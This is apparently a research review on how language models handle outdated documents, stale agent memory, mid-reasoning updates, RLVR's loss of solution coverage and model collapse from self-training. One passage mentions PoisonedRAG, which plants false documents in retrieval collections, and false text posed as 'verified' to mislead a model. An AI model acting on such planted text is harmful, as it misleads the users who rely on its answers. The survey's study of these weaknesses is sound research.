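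Both larger models switched almost perfectly once the prompt specified when the old advice stopped applying, but hardly switched with dates alone. A publication date doesn't show that a replacement exists, so the model would have to recall the replacement from training and connect it to the document. The result fits the missing-observer explanation well, since the decisive information came from outside. However, the smaller models often failed to use that information even when the prompt included it.

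In the two larger models, Ahmed and colleagues also copied the internal values at the question's date from a prompt where the document was valid into the matching prompt where it had expired. This shifted the preference towards the old answer by 7.82 logits in Llama-3.1-70B and 23.08 in Qwen2.5-72B. Logits measure log-odds, so a shift of 7.82 multiplies the odds of the old answer by about 2,500. Copying the values near the document's own date, which was the same in both prompts, shifted the preference by at most 0.04 logits. The components involved also helped compare ordinary dates and numbers, so the models seem to handle expiry with a general comparison mechanism. The test covered at most 20 questions per model, all chosen because the model already switched answers correctly on them, so it only shows how the models use the date when they do use it.

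Recognising that advice is old may not prevent a model from following it. In a separate test, Llama-3.1-8B classed all 87 outdated medical recommendations as superseded. It had known the current answer to 53 of the corresponding questions, yet it got 35 of these wrong when told to follow the document. However, it also classed 39 of the 87 current recommendations as superseded, so its judgement was poor.

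### From a stored statement to a wrong answer

An agent's memory can bring back an old fact even though the agent has stored the new one. Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, gives the example of the cyclist Peter Sagan, which runs as follows in a simple memory system:

1. The agent stores the statement that Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe.
2. Later it stores the statement that he plays for TotalEnergies, and keeps the first one.
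3. A user asks which team Sagan plays for now. The system converts the question and each statement into lists of numbers and ranks the statements by similarity. The question names Sagan but neither team, so the scores are nearly equal. Suppose they are 0.82 for the old statement and 0.81 for the new one.
4. The system puts the old statement first, and the model answers Bora-Hansgrohe.

StaleBench uses 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, of which 468 form the final test. The dates come from Wikidata, a public database, so the systems being tested don't influence which value counts as current. Ranking statements by similarity put an outdated one first for 53.0% of the questions.

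One fix is to put the newer of the two best matches first, while the old statements stay in the context. The current statement then came first 92.5% of the time, up from 46.4%. But when Qwen2.5-14B answered from the five highest-ranked statements, its accuracy fell from 55.8% to 32.9%. GLM-4.6, another open model, improved only from 61.1% to 67.7%.

Murshed confirmed this with two memory systems that returned the same first statement for all 468 questions. One overwrote old versions, and the other kept them further down the list. Qwen2.5-14B answered 98.3% of the questions correctly with the first system and 32.7% with the second. For GLM-4.6, the figures were 97.9% and 68.4%. A developer who checked only the first statement would have rated the two systems as equal.

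Showing the year of each statement removed the difference for Qwen2.5-14B, which then scored 98.3% with either system. Dates helped much more here than in the experiment with outdated documents, probably because the model had both versions and only had to choose the later one, rather than judge a single old document with nothing to compare it to.

### What memory systems do with an update

A system that overwrites old entries must first recognise that two statements describe the same fact. This is easy if both contain "Marcelo Ebrard", and harder if the second contains only "Ebrard". Murshed tested this by replacing full names with short forms after their first appearance. A system that matched names exactly ranked the current fact first 97.2% of the time with full names and 16.9% with short ones. A system that matched by overall similarity, as many memory products do, fell from 85.9% to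 51.3%.

Approximate name matching reached 71.4% with short forms. Applying the same matching to the user's question raised this to 83.1% without further data or model calls. Overwriting also roughly halved the number of stored entries. But it destroys the history, and if the system wrongly merges two different facts, it can't recover the one it lost.

Murshed also tested three memory products and his own version of ERASE, a published method that edits old entries when a new statement arrives. The next table covers 150 facts with full names. The first column of figures counts only memories whose text gave the current value without an old one. The second shows Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy when it answered from what each system returned.

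| System (model that manages the memory) | First memory is current | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything, rank by similarity | 46.0% | 57.3% |
| Mem0 0.1.118 (Qwen2.5-14B) | 57.3% | 72.0% |
| Graphiti as installed (Qwen2.5-14B) | 34.7% | 59.3% |
| Graphiti, valid entries first (Qwen2.5-14B) | 83.3% | 89.3% |
| LangMem (Qwen2.5-14B) | 77.3% | 83.3% |
| LangMem (GLM-4.6) | 14.7% | 61.3% |
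| ERASE (Qwen2.5-14B) | 86.0% | 86.7% |
| ERASE (GLM-4.6) | 95.3% | 98.0% |

Mem0 sometimes gave an entry the identifier of the new statement without changing the entry's text. In Sagan's case, the identifier would point to the statement about TotalEnergies while the text still named Bora-Hansgrohe. The first memory's identifier was current 91.3% of the time, 34 points more often than its text. A later release, 2.0.11, no longer had a step for choosing between adding and updating when storing a statement, and it performed worse.

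Graphiti correctly marked most old entries as invalid, but its default search ignored the marks. LangMem, run with GLM-4.6, merged old and new values into short histories, and the model often picked the wrong value from them.

ERASE did best, but it needs a model call for each new statement. When using Qwen2.5-14B, it also deleted entries about people and organisations that the new statement didn't mention, and for 13.3% of the facts, the memories it returned contained no version, old or new. With short names, even the better configuration put the current fact first only 71.3% of the time, because it couldn't edit old entries that its search had missed. This comparison is small, and the products may have changed since.

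Models can make errors about updated facts even when given only the relevant evidence. *MEMLENS*, a test of memory in long conversations with images by Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), includes questions about a personal detail that changes four times. When given only the relevant statements and images, GPT-5.4 answered 75.9% of these questions correctly, compared with 93.1% of all questions in that check. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.2% correctly, compared with 89.4% of all questions. Some of the errors may come from misreading an image, but the other questions also required images.

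### A premise that changes in mid-reasoning

In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) updated problems while models were still solving them. In one problem, the top 12 students from each of four grades go through an escape room in groups of six, and each group takes 45 minutes. The 48 students form eight groups, so the answer is 360 minutes. Partway through the model's reasoning, an update changes the numbers to ten students per grade and groups of eight, which makes the answer 225 minutes. A model that has already calculated the number of groups must replace that result as well as the original numbers.

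The main tests used three small or mid-sized open models, Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2. Accuracy fell by as much as 60% when the update came late. Although a prompt told the models at the start to expect updates and use them, they often wrote that the update might be a mistake and went back to the original problem. Wu and colleagues call this "self-doubt" and attribute to it about 80% of the errors made when the update came 30% of the way through. GPT-OSS-20B showed it much less than the other two.

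Another model, GPT-5, made those attributions after reading the failed traces. For a better test, the researchers tried to remove the doubt. After the update, they added a few sentences, written as the model's own reasoning, saying that it had verified the update and would now revise its work. This restored accuracy on two sets of easier mathematics questions. On harder competition problems and programming tasks, accuracy improved but did not fully recover, so doubt was only part of the difficulty. The rest may come from the model failing to replace old intermediate results.

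Restarting the problem would avoid those old results, but in most cases it used more tokens in total than giving the model the extra sentences and letting it carry on. This experiment, like those on thinking traps, required editing the reasoning trace, so it did not directly test the strongest models.

### When to trust the newer text

Several of these repairs make a model more likely to accept new information, and therefore easier to mislead. A malicious user or web page could present false text as verified, just as the researchers presented their added sentences. Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier work on PoisonedRAG, an attack that plants false documents in the collection a model searches. But a model that rejected all new information would have to rely on its training data, which can be out of date. Qwen2.5-7B scored only 61% on recent medical reversals.

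Simple arithmetic shows when each policy is better. Let a be the model's accuracy without documents and s the share of retrieved documents that are outdated, and suppose that current documents always give the right answer. A system that always follows the document is right with probability 1−s, and one that always ignores it is right with probability a. Following is better only if

s < 1 − a.

On the recent medical questions, Qwen2.5-7B should follow documents as long as fewer than 39% are outdated. For Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 87%, the limit is 13%. The more accurate a model is without documents, the more reliable the documents must be for it to benefit from always following them.

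A system that could tell which documents were outdated, and ignored only those, would be right with probability

1 − s(1−a).

If 20% of documents were outdated, Claude Opus 4.5 would score 80% by always following them, 87% by never following them and 97% by choosing correctly each time. These figures are calculated as if the model were equally likely to know the answer whether or not the document is outdated. In practice, a recent change may leave both the document and the model's knowledge out of date.

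Preferring recent documents is a crude way to choose between them. Ahmed and colleagues ranked documents by a mixture of relevance and date, with a small bonus for text that mentioned a replacement. When the dates were correct, this reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points in Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o, but more than half were still overturned. When the dates were wrong, the method never picked the current document. An explicit record of what each document replaces, and when it expires, would help more, but somebody has to maintain it.

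### Finding stale facts inside the model

A model's confidence is a poor guide to when it should search for newer information, because it can recall an outdated fact as fluently as a current one. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Geometry of Forgetting* with questions about who leads a government, coaches a team, chairs an organisation or owns a company. Of the outdated answers, 31% had higher confidence than the median correct answer. A filter that flagged the answers with the highest entropy missed 55% of the outdated ones.

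The researchers therefore trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal values. If h is the list of those values as the model begins its answer, the probe estimates the chance that the fact has changed since training as

ŷ = σ(w · h + b),

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training chooses the weights w and the constant b from examples whose history is known from Wikidata.

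The probe's AUC on facts left out of training was between 0.83 and 0.95 in six open models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. Existing methods based on confidence, consistency or general correctness averaged between 0.49 and 0.57, about the same as guessing. An early version of the probe scored higher, but partly because it used the year in the question. The researchers removed much of that advantage by testing only on years after each model's training data ended.

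A model's weights contain no news from after its training, so the probe can't normally detect the change directly. It may instead combine signs that a fact is likely to have expired. For example, football coaches change often, and a coach is more likely to have left after three years than after one. Restricting the test to later years doesn't remove these signs.

Elbadry and colleagues argue against this reading using questions about changes that happened between two models' cutoff dates. On the same questions, the older model received the higher probe score in at least 97.5% of comparisons. But each model had its own probe, trained on labels that already reflected that model's cutoff date, so the probes differed as well as the models. Comparing the probes with one fixed rule based on the cutoff date, the year in the question and the type of job would show how much the models' internal values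 add.

Even a probe that only estimates how long a fact will stay true could help decide when to search. But the probe needs labelled examples and access to the model's internal values, and the researchers have not tested it on frontier models or on gradual changes such as a shift in scientific opinion. The models also seem to make little use of the signal. When the researchers removed a related direction from Llama-2-7B's internal values, none of 300 answers changed.

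## Whether reinforcement learning narrows the solutions a model can find

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can make a model more likely to solve a problem on its first attempt while removing solutions it used to find occasionally. Several groups have observed this loss of coverage, but they disagree about whether better training can prevent it and whether RLVR ever gives a model abilities it lacked before.

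### How rewarding success can remove a solution

Most of the experiments on this question use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common RLVR algorithm. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, often eight, and a verifier gives each a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. GRPO then compares each answer with the rest of its group. If r<sub>i</sub> is the reward of answer i, r̄ the group's average reward and s the standard deviation, the answer's advantage is

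A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − r̄) / s.

The update raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative one. A clipping rule discourages large changes in a single step. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73. If only one is right, its advantage is 2.65, so GRPO strongly reinforces a rare success when one occurs.

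When all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this happens mostly on the problems where the model most needs a new approach. If an approach succeeds 2% of the time, 85% of groups of eight contain no success. Even if training returns to the problem ten times, there is a 20% chance that all 80 answers are wrong. If the approach succeeds only 0.2% of the time, that chance rises to 85%.

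Meanwhile, training on other problems keeps changing the same weights. If those updates favour the model's usual methods, a rare method can become even rarer before training ever rewards it. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which reinforcing successes makes the model explore less, so it finds fewer new successes and training reinforces an even narrower set.

Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 95% of the time and never solves the second. The table shows its average score on the two problems.

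| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.475 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.50 |

The trained model is much better with one attempt, but the untrained model overtakes it at four attempts. In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) calls this pattern pass@k inversion, meaning that training raises pass@1 but lowers pass@k when k is large.

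The trained model is now close to a local optimum. Its attempts at the second problem all fail, so they provide no reward to learn from, and more varied answers could lower its accuracy on the first. Its success rate on the second problem is not exactly zero, because a language model gives every token some probability, but GRPO can reinforce only the answers that the model samples.

### Base models that overtake their trained versions

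Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the current dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared RLVR-trained models with the same models before that training, which they call base models. Their mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B.

The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Tests on programming and on mathematics with images showed the same pattern. In one training run, the share of training problems solved with a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

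Yue and colleagues also found that a base model could solve nearly every problem its trained version could. They then measured how probable the trained model's answers were under the base model, and found that these answers resembled ones the base model was already likely to write. They concluded that RLVR had made existing reasoning more frequent without adding new reasoning. But the probability test used only two competition problems, so it is weak evidence for a claim about reasoning in general.

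Changing the algorithm made little difference. On one test set, the gap between a trained model's pass@1 and the base model's pass@256 was 42.6 points with the best of six algorithms and 43.9 with GRPO. Distillation from a stronger model, however, raised coverage well above the base model's. Yue and colleagues leave open whether reinforcement learning could do the same, and suggest longer training, better exploration and tasks in which a model interacts with an environment over several turns.

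### Training that widens coverage

Later in 2025, Liu and colleagues published ProRL, a method for running reinforcement learning much longer. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), they argued that it could let a model solve some problems that the base model failed even with extensive sampling. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that ProRL's gains came on tasks where the base model did poorly, specifically two-dimensional puzzles built from letters. It also reports its own experiment, in which a model trained with reinforcement learning in stages solved a whole family of artificial puzzles that required a new strategy.

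These results are consistent with the measurements of Yue and colleagues, but they are evidence against a general limit on the solutions RLVR can find. Base models' training data probably included many of the methods needed for school and competition mathematics, so RLVR can add little there except reliability. It has more room to discover new methods on unfamiliar puzzles.

Cai and colleagues report a gain on ordinary mathematics. They first gave each student model 256 attempts at every training problem to find the ones it rarely or never solved. A teacher model then wrote reasoning for 20 of these, and the student trained on that reasoning before GRPO began. They repeated the cycle three times with five student models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Average pass@256 on three test sets rose 9.8 points above the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

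The gain was large for only twenty worked solutions per round, which fits the missing-observer explanation's prediction that a little outside information should help a lot. But the gain did not come from reinforcement learning alone, so it can't show that RLVR discovers new reasoning by itself. The loss from ordinary RLVR was also tiny. Two of the three test sets have only 30 problems each, and if the sets count equally, losing two or three problems across the five models would account for it.

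### Which problems a model loses

Average coverage can hide losses on one group of problems when another group improves, so Zhou sorted the problems into four classes by how often the base model solved them.

- Solved-easy problems had a success rate above 60%.
- Reachable problems had a success rate between 10% and 60%.
- Boundary problems had a success rate below 10% but more than a 40% chance of a success in 256 attempts, which works out as a rate above about 0.2%.
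- Out-of-reach problems had a lower rate than that.

Boundary problems should suffer most. The model already solves easy ones, and on out-of-reach ones it has little to lose. Zhou supports this with a model in which a problem has one correct approach, with probability w, and one wrong one. If training could average over every possible answer, it would change w to

w′ = w e<sup>β</sup> / (w e<sup>β</sup> + 1 − w),

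where β is the strength of the reward. With β = 5, w would rise from 2% to 75%. The reward itself therefore favours the rare approach, and the loss comes from sampling too few answers. That makes it an engineering problem, at least in this simplified case.

Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO three times on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. Pass@1 on the test problems rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 fell only from 69.1% to 68.3%, about as much as it varied between runs. On the easier MATH500 set, pass@256 rose from 96.2% to 97.2%. But on a separate set of 3,000 problems, coverage of boundary problems fell by 39 points.

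The direction of that result fits the theory, but its size is uncertain because the paper's counts conflict. It reports an average of 654 lost boundary problems but only 201 lost problems across all four classes, and doesn't explain the difference.

### Forks in the training data

A model can also lose coverage without any reinforcement learning. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss to "forks in the road", points in a worked solution where several next steps look equally good and the text gives no reason for the one chosen.

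In one experiment, two models of about 0.5 and 1 billion parameters learned to find a path through a small branching graph. The solutions ran either forward from the start, where the model had to pick a branch blindly, or backward from the target, where it had no choice to make. With forward solutions, pass@1 kept improving, but pass@k at large k rose and then fell. The model became highly confident at the fork whether it chose the right branch or the wrong one. With backward solutions, both models quickly became almost perfect and stayed so.

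The backward task was also much easier, and a model that is nearly always right has no alternatives to lose. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment, where they trained a model on school mathematics problems with half the solutions in ordinary language and half in Python. Coverage stayed fairly stable when each problem had solutions of both kinds, but coverage at large k eventually fell sharply when each problem had only one kind, although the overall mix was the same.

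Both experiments used supervised training, in which a model imitates given solutions. Nguyen and colleagues report that RLVR produced the same contrast in the graph task. If so, GRPO is not the only cause, and developers can reduce the loss by choosing different data.

They also recovered some of the lost coverage without further training by encouraging more varied first words, which suggests that training had suppressed the missing solutions without erasing them. Yue and colleagues tried a simpler method, raising the temperature of an RLVR-trained model until its entropy matched the base model's, but its coverage improved only slightly and stayed below the base model's. Added randomness helps little if the right first step has become very unlikely.

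### Changing the weights at random

GRPO explores by sampling different answers from one model. Evolution strategies (ES) explore by making many slightly altered copies of the model. The method adds random noise to all the weights, scores each copy's answers, and moves the original weights towards the noise that scored well. If ε<sub>i</sub> is the noise in copy i, z<sub>i</sub> its score relative to the other copies, N the number of copies and α the step size, the update is

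θ<sub>new</sub> = θ + α (z<sub>1</sub>ε<sub>1</sub> + … + z<sub>N</sub>ε<sub>N</sub>) / N.

Several different copies of a model, each answering a problem once, are at least as likely to produce a correct answer as a single model with the same average accuracy answering the same number of times. For example, if two copies solve a problem 10% and 50% of the time, at least one succeeds 55% of the time, compared with 51% for two attempts by a model that solves it 30% of the time. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the single model that ES produces keeps this advantage, using matched amounts of computation for ES and GRPO. The first three models in the table were trained on school mathematics and given six kinds of test, while the last was trained and tested on harder mathematics. Each cell gives average pass@1, then pass@32.

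| Model | Before training | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 41.0 / 80.2 | 42.9 / 79.9 | 41.5 / 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 44.1 / 78.6 | 47.1 / 77.0 | 45.9 / 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 60.1 / 83.0 | 61.0 / 81.5 | 59.6 / 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7 / 77.4 | 52.9 / 78.0 | 49.9 / 78.9 |

GRPO always gained more first-attempt accuracy (pass@1) than ES, and ES always had higher coverage. But at 7B, ES barely changed coverage and slightly lowered pass@1, so it mostly avoided GRPO's loss of coverage by changing little. GRPO also raised coverage in the last model. Five of the six tests for the first three models used tasks the models weren't trained on, so some of GRPO's loss there may be forgetting rather than a failure to explore.

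Training the last model with ES and then GRPO gave a pass@1 of 52.3%, nearly as high as with GRPO alone, and coverage of 79.2%, higher than with either method alone. The same sequence lowered the Llama model's coverage to 76.5%, below its coverage with GRPO alone.

### Why falling entropy is an unreliable warning

Entropy usually falls as RLVR makes a model more certain. According to *R^3* (2026), Cui and colleagues found in 2025 that entropy collapses early, which limits exploration and makes performance level off too soon. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports this collapse in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose entropy under GRPO dropped sharply from about 0.25 within 50 steps and soon approached zero.

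Cui and colleagues explain the fall with a formula for the change in entropy at one position in the text,

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log p, Δz),

where p is a token's probability and Δz the amount by which the update changes its logit. Entropy falls when updates favour tokens that were already likely. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, entropy is 0.72 bits. Raising the likelier one to 90% lowers entropy to 0.47 bits, while reducing it to 70% raises entropy to 0.88. A model's successes mostly contain tokens that it already considered likely, so reinforcing them usually lowers entropy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise identifies tokens with positive advantages as the main cause.

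Sampling at a higher temperature during training only postpones the collapse, according to work by Luo and colleagues that *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites. But a fall in entropy is not always harmful, because a model that learns to avoid mistakes also becomes more certain. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, separate successful from failed attempts. If p is the success rate, average entropy is

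H = p H<sub>right</sub> + (1−p) H<sub>wrong</sub>.

They found that wrong answers generally had higher entropy than right ones. Suppose entropy averages 0.4 for wrong answers and 0.2 for right ones. If the success rate rises from 30% to 70%, average entropy falls from 0.34 to 0.26, even though the model's right answers are as varied as before.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B and 7B with GRPO and five variants, most of which adjust how training changes entropy. They grouped valid solutions by strategy and measured how much of the original variety remained. The results for the 7B model on MATH500 were as follows.

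| Method | First-attempt accuracy | Pass@64 | Variety of strategies kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.0% | 94.8% | 100% |
| GRPO | 71.8% | 93.0% | 89.6% |
| DAPO | 77.2% | 92.6% | 88.8% |
| KL-Cov | 68.6% | 94.0% | 92.3% |
| EP-GRPO | 73.2% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| GTPO | 71.0% | 89.6% | 85.9% |

GTPO reduced entropy to nearly zero a quarter of the way through training, yet its first-attempt accuracy was nearly the same as GRPO's. Across the methods and both model sizes, higher entropy was not reliably associated with better accuracy. Yu and colleagues conclude that average entropy is an ambiguous measure and that developers should ask which kind of variety a model has lost.

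That conclusion is stronger for accuracy than for coverage. GTPO had the lowest pass@64 at both model sizes, so near-zero entropy accompanied the largest loss of coverage. The variety of strategies tracked coverage more closely than entropy did, and it ranked the methods in the same order as coverage in the five 7B runs with usable coverage results. But each method had only one run per model size, so small differences in the table could be due to chance.

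### Remedies tested on both measures

Zhou tried several changes to GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B and reported first-attempt accuracy and coverage. The base model's pass@256 was 69.1%. The table gives one run per change.

| Change to GRPO | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 68.4% |
| Penalty for moving away from the base model | 23.8% | 70.3% |
| Bonus for high entropy | 22.9% | 70.8% |
| Stopping after 300 of 1,000 updates | 25.0% | 70.2% |
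| Leaving out risky problems | 26.7% | 70.5% |
| Anchoring risky problems to the base model | 28.8% | 73.2% |

The last method gives the original base model eight attempts at each training problem. If at least one succeeds, GRPO trains on the problem as usual. If none does, the program treats the problem as risky and only penalises the model for moving away from its original answers. Zhou tested this method in three runs, and it improved both measures over ordinary GRPO every time. It adds only about 1% to the number of answers the model must generate.

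The comparison with early stopping is the most informative, because the last 700 updates lowered coverage by nearly two points without improving pass@1. All the changes left coverage above the base model's, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that GRPO inevitably narrows it.

The general penalty has a mixed record, however. Yue and colleagues found that a much weaker version left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse. They also found that raising the group size from 8 to 32 answers per problem improved coverage slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one. Yu and colleagues found that EP-GRPO kept the 7B model's coverage at its original level with slightly better accuracy than GRPO, but this result comes from one run.

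### Reasoning or lucky guesses

With enough attempts, a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a set of 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time, and a set of 1,024 would include it 64% of the time. A model's guesses are not random, but a base model could still appear to have greater coverage because it guesses more widely.

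Pass@32 is an even worse measure of reasoning on multiple-choice questions. On GPQA, a science test with four options per question, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 21.4% with one attempt, below chance, and 94.4% with 32. Guessing could produce the second score, so it is almost no evidence of reasoning. Ba and colleagues included GPQA and another multiple-choice test in their averages. Without those two tests, ES still has higher pass@32 than GRPO for all three models that took them, but its lead for the Llama model shrinks from 3.4 points to 2.7.

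Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model could solve. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K and 5 of 6 on AIME, compared with 23 of 25 and 4 of 6 for the trained model. Guessing therefore doesn't explain most of the base models' successes, although the AIME sample is very small. The programming results are stronger evidence because a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by chance, and base models overtook their trained versions on those problems too.

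Without a verifier, the trained model is still the better choice, because a right answer that appears only 2% of the time usually loses a majority vote.

### Testing for new abilities

Much of the dispute depends on what it means for a model to be unable to solve a problem. A model that fails all 256 attempts could still have a success rate as high as about 1.2%, since a model with that rate would fail every attempt 5% of the time. If it fails 100,000 times, the same calculation lowers the limit to 0.003%, but no number of failures brings it to zero. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would eventually contain the right answer. With unlimited attempts, no training could add a new solution, so asking whether training adds solutions makes sense only for a stated number of attempts.

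The base model should get at least as many attempts at a problem as the trained model made on similar problems during training. Zhou's training runs generated about two million answers each, so 256 attempts per problem is a small search by comparison. The problems should require formal proofs or programs that must pass hidden tests, so that guessing doesn't help. Researchers should also control what the base model learns before reinforcement learning, as *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* does, so that they know which methods its earlier training covered.

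They could then train one copy of the model with RLVR alone, one with RLVR plus a few teacher solutions, and one to imitate the model's own correct answers, and test all three on new problems. If the copy trained with RLVR alone reached a 10% success rate on problems that the base model had failed 100,000 times, RLVR would have added an ability in any practical sense. If only the copy given teacher solutions did so, the useful information would have come from the teacher. They could also measure the share of boundary problems lost to check whether the method had narrowed what the model could already do.

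Model size also matters. The largest model that Yue and colleagues trained or tested had 32 billion parameters, and the later experiments with Qwen and Llama models used 8 billion or fewer. A stronger base model solves more problems at least occasionally, so GRPO has more correct solutions to reinforce, but the model can also lose more rare solutions during training.

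## Whether training on one's own output must end in decline

A model can write text far faster than people can, so developers are tempted to train each new model on text written by the previous one. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shumailov and colleagues reported that repeating this makes models lose the rare cases in their original data and then degenerate, which they called model collapse. Later work shows that the outcome depends on what happens to the original data. When a model trains on its own reasoning, the outcome also depends on the reward and on when training stops.

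### How copying loses rare cases

The simplest example uses numbers instead of text. Suppose a "model" is just a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, which has a mean and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean). In each round, a program draws n numbers from the current curve, fits a new curve to them and discards the old one. The standard maximum-likelihood fit chooses the curve that makes the sample most probable. Its variance is

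σ²<sub>new</sub> = [(x<sub>1</sub> − x̄)² + … + (x<sub>n</sub> − x̄)²] / n,

where x̄ is the sample's average. This tends to be slightly too small, because the numbers lie closer to their own average than to the true mean. Its expected value is (n−1)/n times the old variance, so after t rounds

E[σ²<sub>t</sub>] = ((n−1)/n)<sup>t</sup> σ²<sub>0</sub>.

With n = 100, each round removes 1% of the variance on average, so an average of about 37% remains after 100 rounds. A few runs with unusually high variance pull that average up, and the median run keeps only about 13%.

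Rare cases disappear much faster than the variance shrinks. In the original curve, about one number in 370 lies more than three standard deviations from the mean. Once the variance has fallen to 37%, only about one in 1.4 million lies beyond that same distance, assuming the mean hasn't moved.

Dividing by n−1 instead of n when estimating variance removes the average loss of variance but doesn't prevent collapse. The variance still changes by a random percentage each round, and undoing a 50% fall takes a 100% rise. After 100 rounds, the median run has still lost nearly two-thirds of its variance.

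Rare expressions can disappear when a language model is trained on its own text. If an expression occurs in one document in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 documents has a 37% chance of omitting it. If the sample omits it, a model that only reproduced the sample's frequencies would never write it, so no later sample of the model's output could restore it. A real language model would still give it some small probability.

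### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied, also in 2024, that the decline stays bounded if developers keep the real data and add each round's output to it. In the bell curve example, suppose the program fits each new curve to all the numbers so far, starting with n real ones and adding n artificial ones per round. The fit in round s then uses s batches, and the expected variance falls by a fraction of 1/(ns²). The sum of 1/s² over all rounds is π²/6, or about 1.64, so the expected total loss of variance cannot exceed about 1.64/n of the original.

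| Round | Variance left if new data replace old | Variance left if all data stay | Real share if all data stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| 10 | 90% | 98.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 37% | 98.4% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 98.4% | 0.1% |

Even replacing the data does not have to lead to collapse if the samples grow fast enough. If the program starts with 100 numbers and doubles the sample every round, the expected losses are 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, adding up to less than 2%. But the twentieth round would need over 50 million numbers.

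The two sides therefore disagree more about how people will use synthetic data than about the mathematics. The pessimistic result assumes that each generation's output replaces the previous generation's and that samples stay limited, while the optimistic one assumes that someone has kept the real data and can still identify it, or at least that it remains in the training mixture.

They also differ over what counts as collapse. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, cite a 2024 result by Dohmatob and colleagues that even a tiny share of synthetic data can trigger collapse, meaning that a larger training set stops improving the model. For example, if 1% of measurements are one unit too high, their average will be 0.01 too high however many measurements there are. This error limits improvement but doesn't grow from round to round, so the result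 is compatible with Gerstgrasser's bound.

### How small the outside share can be

The loss stays below 2% as the share of real data in the table shrinks towards zero. This contradicts Zenil's earlier argument that a self-training system must degenerate if its share of outside information shrinks towards zero. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim now call that claim too strong in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), because the total correction can still grow without limit as the share shrinks.

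Their model is a mixture. In round t, outside data have weight α<sub>t</sub> and the model's own output has weight 1 − α<sub>t</sub>. Each round multiplies the original error by 1 − α<sub>t</sub>, so the fraction left after t rounds is

β = (1−α<sub>1</sub>)(1−α<sub>2</sub>) … (1−α<sub>t</sub>).

If the outside weights are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1% of the error remains after 99 rounds, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size. Both sequences of weights shrink to zero, but only the first does so slowly enough to remove all the error in the long run. This model leaves out sampling error, so developers can't use it to work out how much outside data a real system needs.

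Zenil and colleagues still hold their broader claim that copying one's own output is not a way to improve. A successor that reproduces its predecessor perfectly is the same model. If it differs because the samples were limited, it could be better or worse, and only an independent test can show which. In the bell-curve example, keeping the real data preserves the first curve but never produces a better one.

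Chen, Wang and Qu describe a possible counterexample, a method that improved a model's programming by training it on its own unchecked output. But the method also adjusted the sampling temperature and cut off unlikely tokens when generating that output, which is already a mild form of selection. It is still unknown how far such gains can go.

### When the model's own vote is the reward

Most self-training on reasoning rewards some of the model's answers and not others. If the reward is based on the model's own confidence or a majority vote among its answers, training can become a self-confirming loop that reinforces the model's most confident mistakes.

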